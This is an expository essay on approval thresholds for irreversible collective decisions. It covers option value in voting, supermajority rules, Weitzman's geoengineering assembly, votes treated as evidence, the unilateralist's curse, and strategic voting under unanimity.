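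Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that every year before humanity settles other star systems is a permanent loss of possible lives, because stars are burning energy that could support enormous numbers of people. He still put safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a catastrophe could forfeit everything they offer. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

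Waiting also means permanently losing access to distant galaxies, because the expansion of the universe carries them beyond the reach of any spacecraft. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put this loss at about one part in five billion of the reachable universe per year. The "long reflection", a proposed period for working out what is valuable before taking major irreversible steps, would therefore lose only about one part in five million even if it lasted a thousand years. A tiny reduction in existential risk would make up for that loss, though it is a vast amount of matter.

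Delay risks a far greater loss if a catastrophe might happen in the meantime and only a timely irreversible act could prevent it. Bostrom suggests that superintelligence could help to counter new bioweapons and avoid war. He cites a model by Binder (2021), in which humanity should wait to launch superintelligence as long as the chance of a safe launch grows by a larger percentage each year than the yearly risk of some other disaster. Suppose this other risk is 0.1 percent a year and superintelligence would end it. If a launch now has an 80 percent chance of going well, a year's delay must raise that chance to more than 80.08 percent. The required improvement is small, but the yearly loss is about five million times the loss from cosmic expansion.

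The loss from a year's delay thus depends heavily on whose interests count. Two members of a group might agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to wait, because one cares mainly about people alive today and the other about all future generations.

### Comparing two irreversible paths

A tiered consent rule that looks only at whether an action can be undone would overlook all these losses. Suppose that twenty governments require fifteen approvals for any irreversible action. Six refusals are then enough to stop one. If the opportunity will exist only this year, the six can make an irreversible decision for everyone, although the rule was meant to prevent small groups from doing that. A better rule would also consider whether the group could still act later:

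| | The action can be undone | The action cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| **The group can still act later** | One actor may go ahead | Require wider agreement, but count the losses during the delay |
| **The group cannot act later** | One actor may go ahead | Compare the two irreversible paths |

Waiting may do harm even when the group can still act later. The governments could approve the malaria mosquitoes next year instead of this year, but people would die of malaria in the meantime, and those deaths are as permanent as the genetic change. Waiting may still be the better choice if another year of research could reveal a serious danger, but the group should weigh the deaths against the chance of finding one.

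The comparison is hardest when the group can neither undo the action nor take it later. It should first look for a step that keeps both options open. Governments might build the means to carry out a project without using them, or take a smaller precaution that makes a larger one possible later. Such a step has drawbacks of its own, and sometimes none exists. The group then has to compare how large and how likely the losses are from acting and from waiting, and consider what it could still learn before the opportunity ends.

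Supporters of a project would have a reason to exaggerate how soon the opportunity will end, just as opponents would have a reason to exaggerate how permanent the effects would be. Gollier and Treich observe that interested parties may exploit a lack of scientific evidence in arguments about precaution. A rule should therefore require evidence for a claimed deadline as well as for a claimed irreversible harm. If the evidence shows that acting and waiting would both cause irreversible losses, irreversibility alone cannot justify making the action harder to approve than to refuse.

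## Does irreversibility justify a supermajority?

Unlike a single decision-maker, a group can be worse off for having the option to wait. Suppose three towns vote on a dam that nobody could later remove. The dam would benefit two of the towns by 1 each and harm the third by 5, but nobody yet knows which town would lose. Each town expects to lose 1 on average, so all three would reject the dam now. If they wait for a survey that identifies the loser, the two winners will approve the dam by two votes to one. Before the survey, every town would therefore rather reject the dam for good than keep the decision open.

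Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, credit the economist Hans Gersbach with the first example of this kind. In a 1993 article, Gersbach describes three voters who choose by simple majority between an irreversible long-run project and the status quo. If they keep the status quo, they can vote on a short-run project later. Gersbach shows that this option to wait can have a negative value.

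If the dam needed all three votes, the losing town would block it. A higher threshold can protect a group from misusing what it learns, but it can also block good projects. Some economists derive the best threshold from how much harm each kind of mistake does. Others derive it from how people vote when they can decide again later.

### A union that nobody can rejoin

In Moldovanu and Rosar's model, a large electorate votes on whether to leave a union. A vote to leave is final, but after a vote to remain, the electorate votes again the next period. In each period, being outside the union is worth 1 to some voters (the winners) and 0 to the others, while being inside is worth ½ to everyone. The share of winners, *p*, changes between periods, for instance because of a recession or a refugee crisis. Voters know the current share and whether they are winners now, but they don't know either for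 future periods.

If the electorate could rejoin at any time, it could treat each period separately. Leaving would yield *p* per voter and remaining would yield ½, so the electorate should be outside the union whenever more than half of the voters are winners, which is the outcome a simple majority vote produces.

If leaving is final, remaining has an additional option value Δ, and the electorate should leave only when the share of winners is at least ½ + Δ. The option value satisfies

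Δ = *d* · E[max(0, Δ + ½ − *p*)],

where *d* is the discount factor, the weight of the next period relative to the present one. If *p* is below the cutoff in the next period, the electorate will be glad that it stayed. It then gains ½ − *p* compared with having left, and it still has the option. If *p* is above the cutoff, it leaves at that point and has gained nothing further by waiting.

Suppose that every share of winners from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Writing *s* for the cutoff ½ + Δ, the average of max(0, *s* − *p*) is *s*²/2, so the condition becomes *s* = ½ + *d* · *s*²/2. Its solution is

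*s* = (1 − √(1 − *d*))/*d*.

| Weight of the next period (*d*) | Best threshold for leaving | Chance of reaching it in any one vote |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 76% | 24% |
| 0.99 | 91% | 9% |

Voters are less cautious than this on their own. At *d* = 0.9 the option value is 0.26, but a current winner gains ½ immediately by leaving. Winners therefore vote to leave and losers vote to remain, just as they would if there were no future. Under simple majority, the electorate leaves as soon as 51 percent are winners, although it would do better to wait for 76 percent. The higher threshold makes up for the option value that their votes do not reflect.

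The United Kingdom voted in June 2016 to leave the European Union, with 52 percent in favor. That referendum used a simple majority rule, as did the independence referendums in Quebec in 1995 and Scotland in 2014. Montenegro required 55 percent in its 2006 independence referendum, and supporters narrowly reached it. If all shares are equally likely, 55 percent is the best threshold when *d* is about one third. An annual discount factor of 0.9 compounds to about one third over ten years, so 55 percent would suit a country whose circumstances change about once a decade. If they changed every year, the best threshold at the same annual discount factor would be 76 percent.

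### Leaving when nobody wants to

Sometimes the electorate should never leave. Suppose only 40 percent of voters are winners on average. Even in a period when everyone would gain from leaving, each voter would gain ½ now and then lose an average of 0.1 in every later period. At *d* = 0.95 the later losses add up to 1.9, so even the current winners would rather remain forever than leave.

Under simple majority, the electorate may leave anyway. Moldovanu and Rosar explain that a voter who expects the others to leave soon has little reason to hold out. In one distribution from the family they use for illustration, the average share of winners is 40 percent, and winners are in the majority about 35 percent of the time. If voters expect the electorate to leave the next time winners have a majority, remaining now improves their future by only 0.42, and a current winner would have to give up 0.5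 to get it. The winners therefore vote to leave, and the expectation comes true. If voters instead expect everyone to remain, remaining is worth 1.9 and they all vote for it. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no voter has a reason to vote differently given what the others do. In this example, a threshold of 57 percent is enough to eliminate the bad equilibrium, because leaving would then take longer on average, which makes it worthwhile to hold out.

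In the bad equilibrium, each voter loses about 1.6 on average at *d* = 0.95 and about 9.5 at *d* = 0.99, and the loss grows without limit as *d* approaches 1. Too high a threshold does much less harm in this model. When the average share of winners is above one half, it delays a good decision, but the loss approaches a value below 1 as voters become more patient, because some current losers start voting to leave. They expect to gain later and do not want to wait that long.

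The conclusion that it is safer to set the threshold too high than too low therefore depends on the losers being farsighted. If they voted only on their present interests, a very high threshold could keep the electorate in the union for a very long time. The model also leaves out unanimity and assumes an electorate so large that no single vote can change the outcome, so it lends little support to giving each of twenty governments a veto.

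### Voting again after a narrow result

Shortly before the Brexit referendum, Nigel Farage, then leader of the UK Independence Party, said that a 52–48 vote to remain would be "unfinished business by a long way", but that a two-thirds vote would settle the matter. Moldovanu and Rosar turn this into a rule that makes a decision final only if one side wins by a set margin. After a narrower result, the country remains in the EU for now and votes again in the next period.

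If the electorate should never leave and voters care enough about the future, this two-sided rule eliminates the bad equilibrium whatever the margin. Losers always vote to remain, so the vote to leave fails in periods when they are the majority. Voters who fear a bad decision later would use such a period to make remaining permanent. Remaining today then probably leads to remaining forever, which is much better for the winners than leaving, so they vote to remain too. In the example with 40 percent winners, this works whenever *d* is above about 0.89.

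The margin of the vote still matters if leaving is sometimes the right choice. The rule also works only if the electorate can bind itself to remain, which may be impossible or unwise. For example, governments that permanently rejected the malaria mosquitoes after one lopsided vote would also be making an irreversible decision.

*Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (2026) gives a related result for votes that arrive gradually. A planner wants to know what the majority prefers, and each additional vote improves the estimate. The best rule is to wait until one side's lead is large enough relative to the remaining uncertainty. The required lead depends on turnout and time, because the planner weighs what they could still learn from the outstanding votes against the harm from delay.

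### When a supermajority is unnecessary

Irreversibility does not always call for a supermajority. In Moldovanu and Rosar's basic model, every voter either clearly gains or clearly loses, so the median voter cares more about the current decision than the average voter does. If most voters are instead nearly indifferent, a majority may be too reluctant to choose the irreversible option, even when the total gain justifies it. In one example, 20 percent of voters have strong interests and most of the others are nearly indifferent. Simple majority is then the best threshold, unless a minority is allowed to decide.

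The best rule also depends on whether the same people keep winning. If today's winners are somewhat more likely to win tomorrow, they become more eager to leave, and a supermajority can be even more useful. But if everyone's gains and losses stay the same forever, waiting serves no purpose, as in the valley without a study, and simple majority is best again. Messner and Polborn find the same when voters' preferences never change.

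### A project that can wait

Messner and Polborn consider an odd number of voters and two periods. In each period, a project costs every voter *c* and gives each winner a benefit of 1, so winners gain 1 − *c* and losers lose *c*. In the main version of the model, each voter has a 50 percent chance of winning in each period, independently of the other voters and of the other period. When they first vote, voters know only whether they would win in the first period. If they approve the project, it stays in place for both periods. If they reject it, they learn whether they would win in the second period and vote again.

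The group must set its threshold before it knows *c*, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. Messner and Polborn argue that a constitution could hardly set a different threshold for each level of *c*, because people would dispute how costly a project was. If the first vote were final, simple majority would be best. With a second vote, the best threshold is between 7/11 (about 64 percent) and two-thirds, apart from rounding to a whole number of voters. Simple majority is then worse than every other threshold they consider, including unanimity.

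The main reason is that the threshold changes how people vote. In a large group under simple majority, a rejected project has about a 50 percent chance of passing next time. Under a two-thirds rule, it has almost none. The following table shows how this affects two voters, one who would lose now from a good project and one who would win now from a bad project:

| | Good project (*c* = 0.2), current loser | Bad project (*c* = 0.8), current winner |
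|---|---|---|
| Approve now | −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 |
| Wait, under simple majority | ½ · 0.3 = 0.15 | ½ · (−0.3) = −0.15 |
| Wait, under a two-thirds rule | about 0 | about 0 |

Under simple majority, a voter who would lose today rejects a project with a positive expected value, hoping it will pass when it suits them better. A voter who would gain today accepts a project with a negative expected value, because it may pass later anyway and they would at least get today's gain. Under a two-thirds rule, the first voter accepts the positive-value project and the second rejects the negative-value one, and both choices are better for the group. In a very large group, the average benefit per voter is about 0.10 under simple majority and about 0.19 under a two-thirds rule.

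These numbers support a supermajority in general more than they support two-thirds in particular. When thousands of voters each have an even chance of winning, the share of winners is almost always close to half. A 60 percent rule and unanimity then produce nearly the same decisions, so any clear supermajority does about equally well. The exact threshold matters more in a small committee.

The option to wait can also harm the group as a whole. With more than five voters, a single final vote by simple majority gives a better average result than two votes under the best supermajority rule. Voters facing a final decision cannot wait for a better moment and do not have to fear a later vote. When winners have a majority, the single vote also approves some moderately costly projects that a supermajority rule would usually block. The difference disappears as the group becomes very large.

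Messner and Polborn find that the group can avoid this harm by using different thresholds in the two periods. The first should be close to a simple majority in a large group, so that the group can act, and the second should be at least 7/11, to discourage people from holding out. In practice, supporters of a rejected project could present it as a new one to get the lower threshold again. Fahrenberger and Gersbach instead propose "minority voting", which changes who votes. A committee first decides by simple majority on a project that may have long-lasting effects, and only the members who lost that vote may vote in the next period. This works better than repeated simple majority if the members are risk-averse enough.

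### What if the group can undo the project?

The two models give different results for reversible actions. In the model of Moldovanu and Rosar, the best threshold falls to a simple majority when the electorate can rejoin the union. Messner and Polborn extend their model so that the group may be able to end a project after the first period at no cost, and the best threshold does not fall. With at least 31 voters and up to a 50 percent chance that the project can be undone, it is between 7/11 and 3/4. A calculation for 51 voters gives the same range when the chance is higher, and within that range the best threshold rises as undoing becomes more likely.

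Three assumptions produce the difference:

| | Moldovanu and Rosar | Messner and Polborn |
|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses | A winner gains as much as a loser loses | The ratio varies from project to project |
| Share of winners | Can change greatly between periods | Stays close to half in a large group |
| Undoing the action | A simple majority can do it | Takes the same supermajority as starting it |

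When winners gain as much as losers lose, counting votes measures the total benefit. If the share of winners also changes a lot, the group gains by following the current majority in each period. But in Messner and Polborn's model, the majority in a large group is always narrow, and nobody can tell from its votes whether *c* is large or small. If a simple majority can both start and stop projects, good and bad projects are about equally likely to run, and the average benefit is close to zero.

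Under a supermajority rule, the group will rarely find enough votes to reverse its first decision, so voters have to consider both periods. Everyone approves projects with *c* below about ¼, and most other projects fail. The average benefit is again about 0.19. The high threshold therefore works by making a project hard to undo even when undoing it is technically easy.

A tiered consent rule needs nearly the opposite for reversible actions, because it relies on people being able to stop harmful projects quickly. Messner and Polborn did not examine a rule with one threshold for starting a project and another for stopping it. Their result is a reason to doubt that reversibility alone justifies a low threshold for starting a project, but it does not show that the lower tier should require a supermajority.

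Moldovanu and Rosar give the lower tier more support, though their reversible case uses simple majority rather than unilateral initiative. The two rules could have similar results in practice. If one actor may start a project and a majority may stop it at any time, the project continues only while at least half the group accepts it. The main difference is the harm that occurs before the majority acts. However, a majority could continue a project that helps its own members slightly and hurts the minority badly. Limiting the harm to others would help, as would compensating them. Messner and Polborn point out that if gains and losses were observable and voters could pay each other, any majority threshold would lead the group to approve exactly the projects whose total gains exceed their total losses.

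### Learning by trying

In both models, voters learn more about their interests even if they do nothing. For many reforms, though, they have to try the policy to learn whether it benefits them. In *Learning While Voting*, Strulovici (2010) studies a group that can try a new policy and return to the old one whenever a majority wishes. Each member may or may not benefit from the new policy. Those who do benefit find out at random times, and those who have had no good news gradually become more pessimistic.

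One of Strulovici's examples is a community that shares its earnings equally and considers a trial in which people choose their own tasks and keep what they earn. If many discover a talent, they may form a majority and make the change permanent, leaving the untalented behind. Strulovici calls this the loser trap. If few discover a talent early on, the others may end the trial, which he calls winner frustration. Both risks make people less willing to begin the trial.

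Suppose that the new policy pays winners 2 and everyone else nothing, the old policy pays everyone 1, and a trial identifies the winners almost immediately, one after another. A person deciding alone would try it however small the chance of winning. A group of 21 under simple majority would refuse if each member had less than a 45 percent chance. Once ten winners are known, the other eleven members still have a majority, but one more winner would end it. A member who is still unsure has a 1 in 11 chance of being that winner. Otherwise they must live with the new policy, under which they have only a chance *q* of winning. Continuing is worthwhile for them only if

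(1/11) · 2 + (10/11) · 2*q* > 1,

that is, if *q* is above 0.45. If the unsure members would stop at that point, the early winners would lose the new policy as well, so nobody has a good reason to start.

Strulovici proves that under simple majority such groups always experiment less than is best for their members overall. Changing to another fixed threshold does not reliably solve the problem, and no single threshold is best in all cases. Requiring unanimity for the new policy, for example, removes the loser trap but makes winner frustration worse. A threshold that rises over time can solve the problem. The trial needs few votes to continue at first and more later, because a good policy should by then have produced more known winners. The group has to fix the schedule in advance, because members who control one vote would again favor themselves if they could set the threshold for the next.

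Of these models, this one comes closest to supporting a very low threshold for reversible projects. It also suggests that permission to start a project should not be permission to continue it indefinitely. But the result depends on the kind of news people expect. If people learn that a policy is bad through accidents, a low threshold for continuing would be dangerous, because members who have not yet been harmed may ignore those who have and continue the trial for too long.

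Real voters may also behave differently from those in the theory. *Collective experimentation* (Freer, Martinelli and Wang, 2020) compared simple majority in the laboratory with the rule that was best in the paper's model, which allowed no votes during the trial. Simple majority did better, apparently because players' mistakes do less harm under it. A schedule that is best in theory may therefore need a way for people to correct a trial that is going wrong.

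### Agreeing before the winners are known

Waiting can reveal who would gain from a project, and that can make wide agreement impossible. Ginzburg (2024), in *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance*, gives the example of a railway through two regions. Both must agree to build it and share the cost, but only one will get the factory that the railway attracts. Suppose that the factory is worth 1, the railway costs each region 0.3, and region A has a 60 percent chance of getting the factory. Region A then expects to gain 0.3 and region B 0.1, so both would benefit on average from building now. Once the firm announces where it will put the factory, the region that won't get it faces a certain loss of 0.3 and vetoes the railway, even though the two regions together would still gain 0.4.

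The regions may nevertheless wait too long. In Ginzburg's model, news that A will get the factory tends to arrive sooner than news that B will, so the longer the regions hear nothing, the more likely B is to get it. Region B therefore delays, but it must agree before A becomes too pessimistic to vote for the railway. A higher cost makes A give up sooner, so B must also agree sooner, which leaves less time for an announcement that would end the project. With Ginzburg's illustrative parameters, raising the cost to each region from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the chance of approval from 51 to 62 percent, although it makes the railway worse for both regions.

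Ginzburg finds that a deadline for approval is often best and that a compulsory minimum delay never improves the result. This need not contradict the case for waiting to learn, because the regions in his model already know what the railway is worth in total and can learn only who will benefit. A group considering the malaria mosquitoes could learn something more useful by waiting, such as whether the altered genes harm other species. But it could also learn which countries would profit most, and the others might then refuse. If the group needs nearly everyone's consent, it should therefore agree early on how to share the gains and losses, before its members know who will receive them, and decide on the project itself after the safety research is done.

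## How many should have to agree when one mistake is worse than the other?

A group that votes only once cannot wait, but it still has to choose an approval threshold. If a wrongful approval would do far more harm than a wrongful block, requiring more than a simple majority seems natural. How much more depends on why the members disagree. When their interests conflict, a refusal usually means that the project would hurt the member who refuses, but when they all want the same thing, it is evidence that the project is bad for everyone. In the latter case, the best threshold can be surprisingly close to one half.

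### Harm to the outvoted

Buchanan and Tullock assume that people's interests conflict, and ask which threshold a person would choose for the group before knowing what projects will come up. A higher threshold reduces that person's external costs, which are the losses from projects that others approve against their wishes. But it increases their share of the decision costs, which are the time and effort of reaching agreement. The best threshold minimizes the sum of these two costs.

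Suppose a group of 20 requires *k* members to agree, with external costs of *S* · (20 − *k*) and decision costs of *k*², where *S* is higher for kinds of decision that can hurt people more. The total is lowest at *k* = *S*/2, so the best threshold is 11 if *S* is 22 and 16 if *S* is 32. In this account, one half has no special status, and a group should require more agreement when *S* is higher.

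In 1998 the economist Joel Guttman replied that people also lose when a group rejects a good project. Suppose a project would benefit 19 members by 1 each and harm the last member by 2. Under unanimity that member can block it, and the group misses a net gain of 17. Guttman argued that once such losses are counted, unanimity is not ideal even if reaching agreement takes no time or effort, and that simple majority does best when gains and losses are roughly symmetric.

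Messner and Polborn point out that the threshold would matter much less if the winners could compensate the loser. But compensation may be impossible, perhaps because nobody can verify the loss or because money cannot make up for it. Hoffer and Niederjohn note that later research has concentrated on whether simple majority or unanimity is more efficient. When one mistake is worse than the other, the best threshold may lie between simple majority and unanimity.

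### A large majority to start, a minority to stop

In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2015) derived such a threshold for solar geoengineering, such as the aerosol program in the twenty-nation example. He puts the cost at roughly $8 billion a year, which one medium-sized economy could pay alone. Countries want different amounts of cooling, and without rules, the country that wants the most sets the level for everyone, because the others cannot easily counteract it.

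In Weitzman's model, a country suffers a fixed loss for each unit of cooling above the level it wants (a wrongful approval, from its point of view) and another fixed loss for each unit below that level (a wrongful block). He defines

λ = loss from wrongful approval / (loss from wrongful approval + loss from wrongful block).

If the group adds one more unit of cooling, the share *s* of voters who want it gain *s* · (1 − λ) in total, and the rest lose (1 − *s*) · λ. The gain is greater than the loss when *s* is greater than λ, so an increase should require a share of λ. By the same reasoning, the group should reduce the cooling as soon as a share of 1 − λ wants less.

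Weitzman proposes treating too much geoengineering as three times as bad as too little, which makes λ 3/4. He acknowledges that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Countries would vote in an international assembly, with votes weighted by population. An increase in geoengineering would need three quarters of the votes, while one quarter could force a decrease.

For example, suppose that 21 equally populous countries want 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 21 units of cooling. Each unit too many costs a country 3, and each unit too few costs it 1. The thresholds then compare as follows:

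| Votes needed for an increase | Resulting level of cooling | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 630 |
| 11 | 11 | 220 |
| 16 | 6 | 165 |
| 21 | 1 | 210 |

The three-quarters rule, which requires 16 votes, does best. Unanimity does slightly better than simple majority in this example, but it gives up most of the cooling because the country that wants the least must agree.

The right of a quarter to force a decrease matters especially for a tiered consent rule, because it lets people stop a project with far fewer votes than they needed to start it. But a sudden stop can also be dangerous. Weitzman mentions dependency among the risks of geoengineering, but he assumes in his model that each missing unit of cooling does the same limited harm. He also assumes that every country has the same ratio between the two losses. He admits he has no good answer to why countries would join such an assembly,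 and calls the proposal almost surely naive.

The threshold in this model rises quickly as the mistakes become more unequal. If a wrongful approval is 100 times as bad as a wrongful block, λ is 100/101 and approval requires about 99 percent of the votes, which is close to giving every voter a veto.

### Votes as evidence

A much lower threshold can be enough if the members want the same thing and disagree only about the facts. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best rule for such groups in 1982, and Ruth Ben-Yashar and Nitzan later extended it to mistakes that do unequal harm. Suppose each of *n* members judges a project correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, and good and bad projects are equally common. Let *L* be the loss from approving a bad project divided by the loss from blocking a good one.

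A yes vote is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely for a good project as for a bad one. For a no vote it is the other way around, so one yes and one no cancel out. After *y* yes votes and *n* − *y* no votes, the odds that the project is good are

(*p*/(1 − *p*))^(2*y* − *n*).

The group should approve the project if these odds are greater than *L*. Taking logarithms gives the threshold:

*y* > *n*/2 + ln(*L*) / (2 · ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))).

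With *p* = 0.7 and *L* = 100, the last term is about 2.7. A group of 11 needs 9 yes votes, or 82 percent, but a group of 101 needs only 54, or 53 percent.

The required share falls because the strength of the evidence depends on the lead of yes votes over no votes, which has to be seven in both groups. Each extra yes vote multiplies the odds by 7/3. A lead of seven therefore makes the odds 377 to 1, while a lead of five makes them only 69 to 1. Seven votes are most of a group of 11 but a small part of a group of 101. For the same reason, the threshold rises slowly as the mistakes become more unequal:

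| Loss ratio *L* | Yes votes needed out of 11 | Yes votes needed out of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 51 |
| 10 | 7 | 52 |
| 100 | 9 | 54 |
| 1,000,000 | more than 11 | 59 |

Even a unanimous vote by 11 members makes the odds that an action is good only about 11,000 to 1, so a committee of that size should never approve an action if *L* is a million. At *L* = 100, 11 members approve only 31 percent of good projects and about one bad project in 1,700. A group of 101 approves more than 99.9 percent of good projects and fewer than one bad project in a million. If the judgments are independent, adding members is much better than requiring near-unanimity from a few.

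If nine out of ten proposals of some kind are bad, the group should multiply *L* by 9 in the formula, which raises the thresholds at *L* = 100 to 10 of 11 and 55 of 101. If some members judge better than others, the group should weight each member's vote by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A member who is right 90 percent of the time then counts for about 2.6 members who are right 70 percent of the time.

According to *Committee decisions*, the best threshold for a large group depends only on how precise the members' information is, so members do not have to agree exactly on how bad each mistake is. The best threshold can still be a supermajority if members recognize good projects more reliably than bad ones. For instance, if each member approves 90 percent of good projects but also half of the bad ones, the best threshold for a very large group is about 73 percent, whatever *L* is.

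### When everyone makes the same mistake

The low threshold for large groups depends on members making their errors independently. Suppose that one bad project in 100 has a hidden flaw that no member can notice, perhaps because they all rely on the same faulty safety test. Members will vote on projects with this flaw as they would on good ones. The odds that a project is good then can't exceed 100 to 1, however large the majority. If *L* is 100 or more, the group should not approve a project even if all 101 members favor it.

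A higher threshold would not solve this problem, because a project with such a flaw is as likely to reach the threshold as a good one. The group needs other evidence that would reveal the flaw, such as a second safety test that uses different methods and data.

Unanimity can even be a warning sign. If each of 101 members had an independent 70 percent chance of recognizing a good project, about 71 would vote for it, and a unanimous vote would be practically impossible. *When Consensus Acquits* similarly explains a Talmudic rule that a court could not convict a defendant if all its judges voted to convict. On this reading, the rule guarded against courts whose judges were no longer free to disagree.

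### Acting alone

Under the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic actor ignores the evidence in everyone else's refusals. If 20 actors are each right 70 percent of the time, one yes vote and 19 no votes make the odds about 4 million to 1 that the project is bad. Even with only four actors, there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one will start a project that is harmful by one standard deviation of their errors in judging its value.

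Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people who care about the common good and can each start or block a project. Each should become less willing to act alone, until the group is no more likely to wrongly start or block a project than it would be without the unilateralist's curse. Sharing information may resolve the disagreement. If it doesn't, or if they cannot communicate, each can ask how good the project is likely to be if their own estimate is the most optimistic. A sensible bidder at an auction reasons similarly, because the winner is often the person who overestimated the prize's value.

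Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious such an actor should be when the true values of projects vary as much as the errors in judging them. With two actors, each should go ahead only if the estimated value is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four, the threshold rises to one standard deviation. Actors can also keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a majority vote or an existing authority. Even a norm that the tallest person decides would remove the curse, though few people would accept it.

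It is less clear who should vote. If only those able to carry out a project may vote, the result may be biased in its favor, because some people will have given up that ability after deciding the project was wrong. Such a vote would also exclude the millions of other people the project might affect. But Bostrom and colleagues see reasons to exclude a country that plans to go ahead whatever the result, since it wants to influence other countries' decisions without limiting its own.

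Much progress has come from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly favor conformity, and the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this to defend unilateral action. But Bostrom and colleagues add that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have usefully offset too much deference to authority. History is also a poor guide to catastrophes that nobody would survive, because none could appear in the record.

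The principle is less convincing when the actors have different values. An actor learns little from the refusals of people who do not care about doing good, and deferring to them could mean abandoning good projects. This is a reason to apply the principle mainly to irreversible actions.

### Strategic voting under unanimity

Unanimity may not be the safest rule even when wrongful approvals are the worse mistake. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed this in *Convicting the Innocent*, using a model in which a jury must be unanimous to convict and jurors consider when their votes matter. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote guilty. If eleven other jurors think the defendant is guilty, the defendant probably is, so a juror whose own impression suggests innocence may vote guilty too. But the others may be voting guilty for the same reason, which makes a unanimous verdict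 less reliable than it looks.

The same problem can arise when 12 members vote on a project. The table compares unanimity with the best threshold for two loss ratios, with *p* = 0.7 and good and bad projects equally common:

| Loss ratio *L* | Approvals needed | Chance a bad project goes ahead | Chance a good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 21% | 52% |
| 1 | 7 | 4% | 88% |
| 100 | 12 | 0.01% | 5% |
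| 100 | 9 | 0.2% | 49% |

When the two mistakes are equally bad, unanimity leads to more of both. Under unanimity, members who think the project is bad still vote for it 82 percent of the time, while under the seven-vote rule nobody has a reason to vote against their own judgment. The chance of a wrongful approval under unanimity also rises with group size, from 14 percent with three members to 21 percent with 12, and approaches 23 percent in very large groups.

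The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* points out that raising the threshold for conviction can make wrongful convictions more likely, even though Blackstone's maxim seems to favor a higher threshold.

This paradox matters less when the mistakes are very unequal. At *L* = 100, members who think the project is bad vote for it only 24 percent of the time, and unanimity prevents almost all wrongful approvals, but it also blocks 95 percent of good projects. Even if one wrongful approval counts as much as 100 wrongful blocks, the nine-vote rule does better overall.

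*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) replied that real jurors talk before they vote, and that a hung jury usually leads to a mistrial, not an acquittal. Jurors who share their impressions do not have to guess them from the votes. And if acquittal also requires unanimity, a juror's vote can matter when all the others favor acquittal, so jurors can no longer assume that it matters only when the others think the defendant is guilty. Coughlan found that when either feature is added to the model, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then leads to fewer errors than any other rule.

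The argument about mistrials applies less well to a tiered consent rule, because a single refusal would leave things as they are, much as an acquittal does. The argument about discussion could apply if members want similar things and have no reason to mislead each other. However, *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people have thought.

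Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory in the laboratory with juries of three and six. Under unanimity, many jurors voted to convict even though their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. Contrary to the prediction, the juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both results by allowing for voting errors. Under unanimity, a single mistaken vote for acquittal prevents a conviction. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries and a stricter standard of proof, also found strategic voting, but less than the theory predicts.

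A group can also keep the veto without requiring everyone to vote yes. In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe studied majority rule with veto power. Under this rule, a proposal passes if a majority supports it and nobody uses a separate veto, so members with mild doubts can vote no without stopping it. The rule worked better than unanimity in the experiments, although how the researchers presented the veto affected the results. A tiered consent rule could use this design for its highest tier, so that members would save the veto for serious objections.

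### The cost of delay

High thresholds also slow a group down. Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *On the Optimal Majority Rule*, model a committee that considers one random proposal after another and adopts the first that gets enough votes. Members vote for a proposal if they prefer it to waiting for another. In one example, the average benefit of a proposal is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 3, and each member's own benefit differs from that average by up to 1 in either direction. Benefits lose 5 percent of their value with each period of waiting. For a very large committee, the model gives these results:

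| Approval threshold | Proposals that pass | Average number of proposals considered | Expected value per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 38% | 2.6 | 2.07 |
| 50% | 23% | 4.3 | 2.18 |
| 75% | 13% | 7.4 | 2.07 |
| 100% | 8% | 13 | 1.78 |

Under unanimity, a proposal has to satisfy even the member who benefits least from it, so the committee rejects many good proposals. With a 25 percent threshold, the committee decides quickly but accepts worse proposals. The best threshold equals the chance that a given member benefits more than average from a proposal, which is one half in this example. A threshold of three quarters reduces the expected value by 5 percent, while unanimity reduces it by 18 percent.

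Compte and Jehiel note that unanimity can do better than majority rule if some proposals are very wasteful and the members are patient. Those conditions are closer to the case of an irreversible catastrophe, where a group can accept some delay to avoid a terrible choice. Compte and Jehiel (2024) also find that suitable separate votes by groups with conflicting interests can remove the inefficiencies of a single vote. For example, countries that expect to gain from a project and countries that expect to lose from it could vote separately.

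Groups also lose time when they keep a vote open after the result is clear. *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* describes a rule that ends a vote once one side has a large enough lead. The required lead grows slowly with the ratio of the value of a correct decision to the loss from delay. In an approximate version of the rule, raising that ratio from 100,000 to 10 million increases the required lead by about a fifth. As the deadline approaches, fewer new votes are likely to arrive, and the required lead shrinks to zero.

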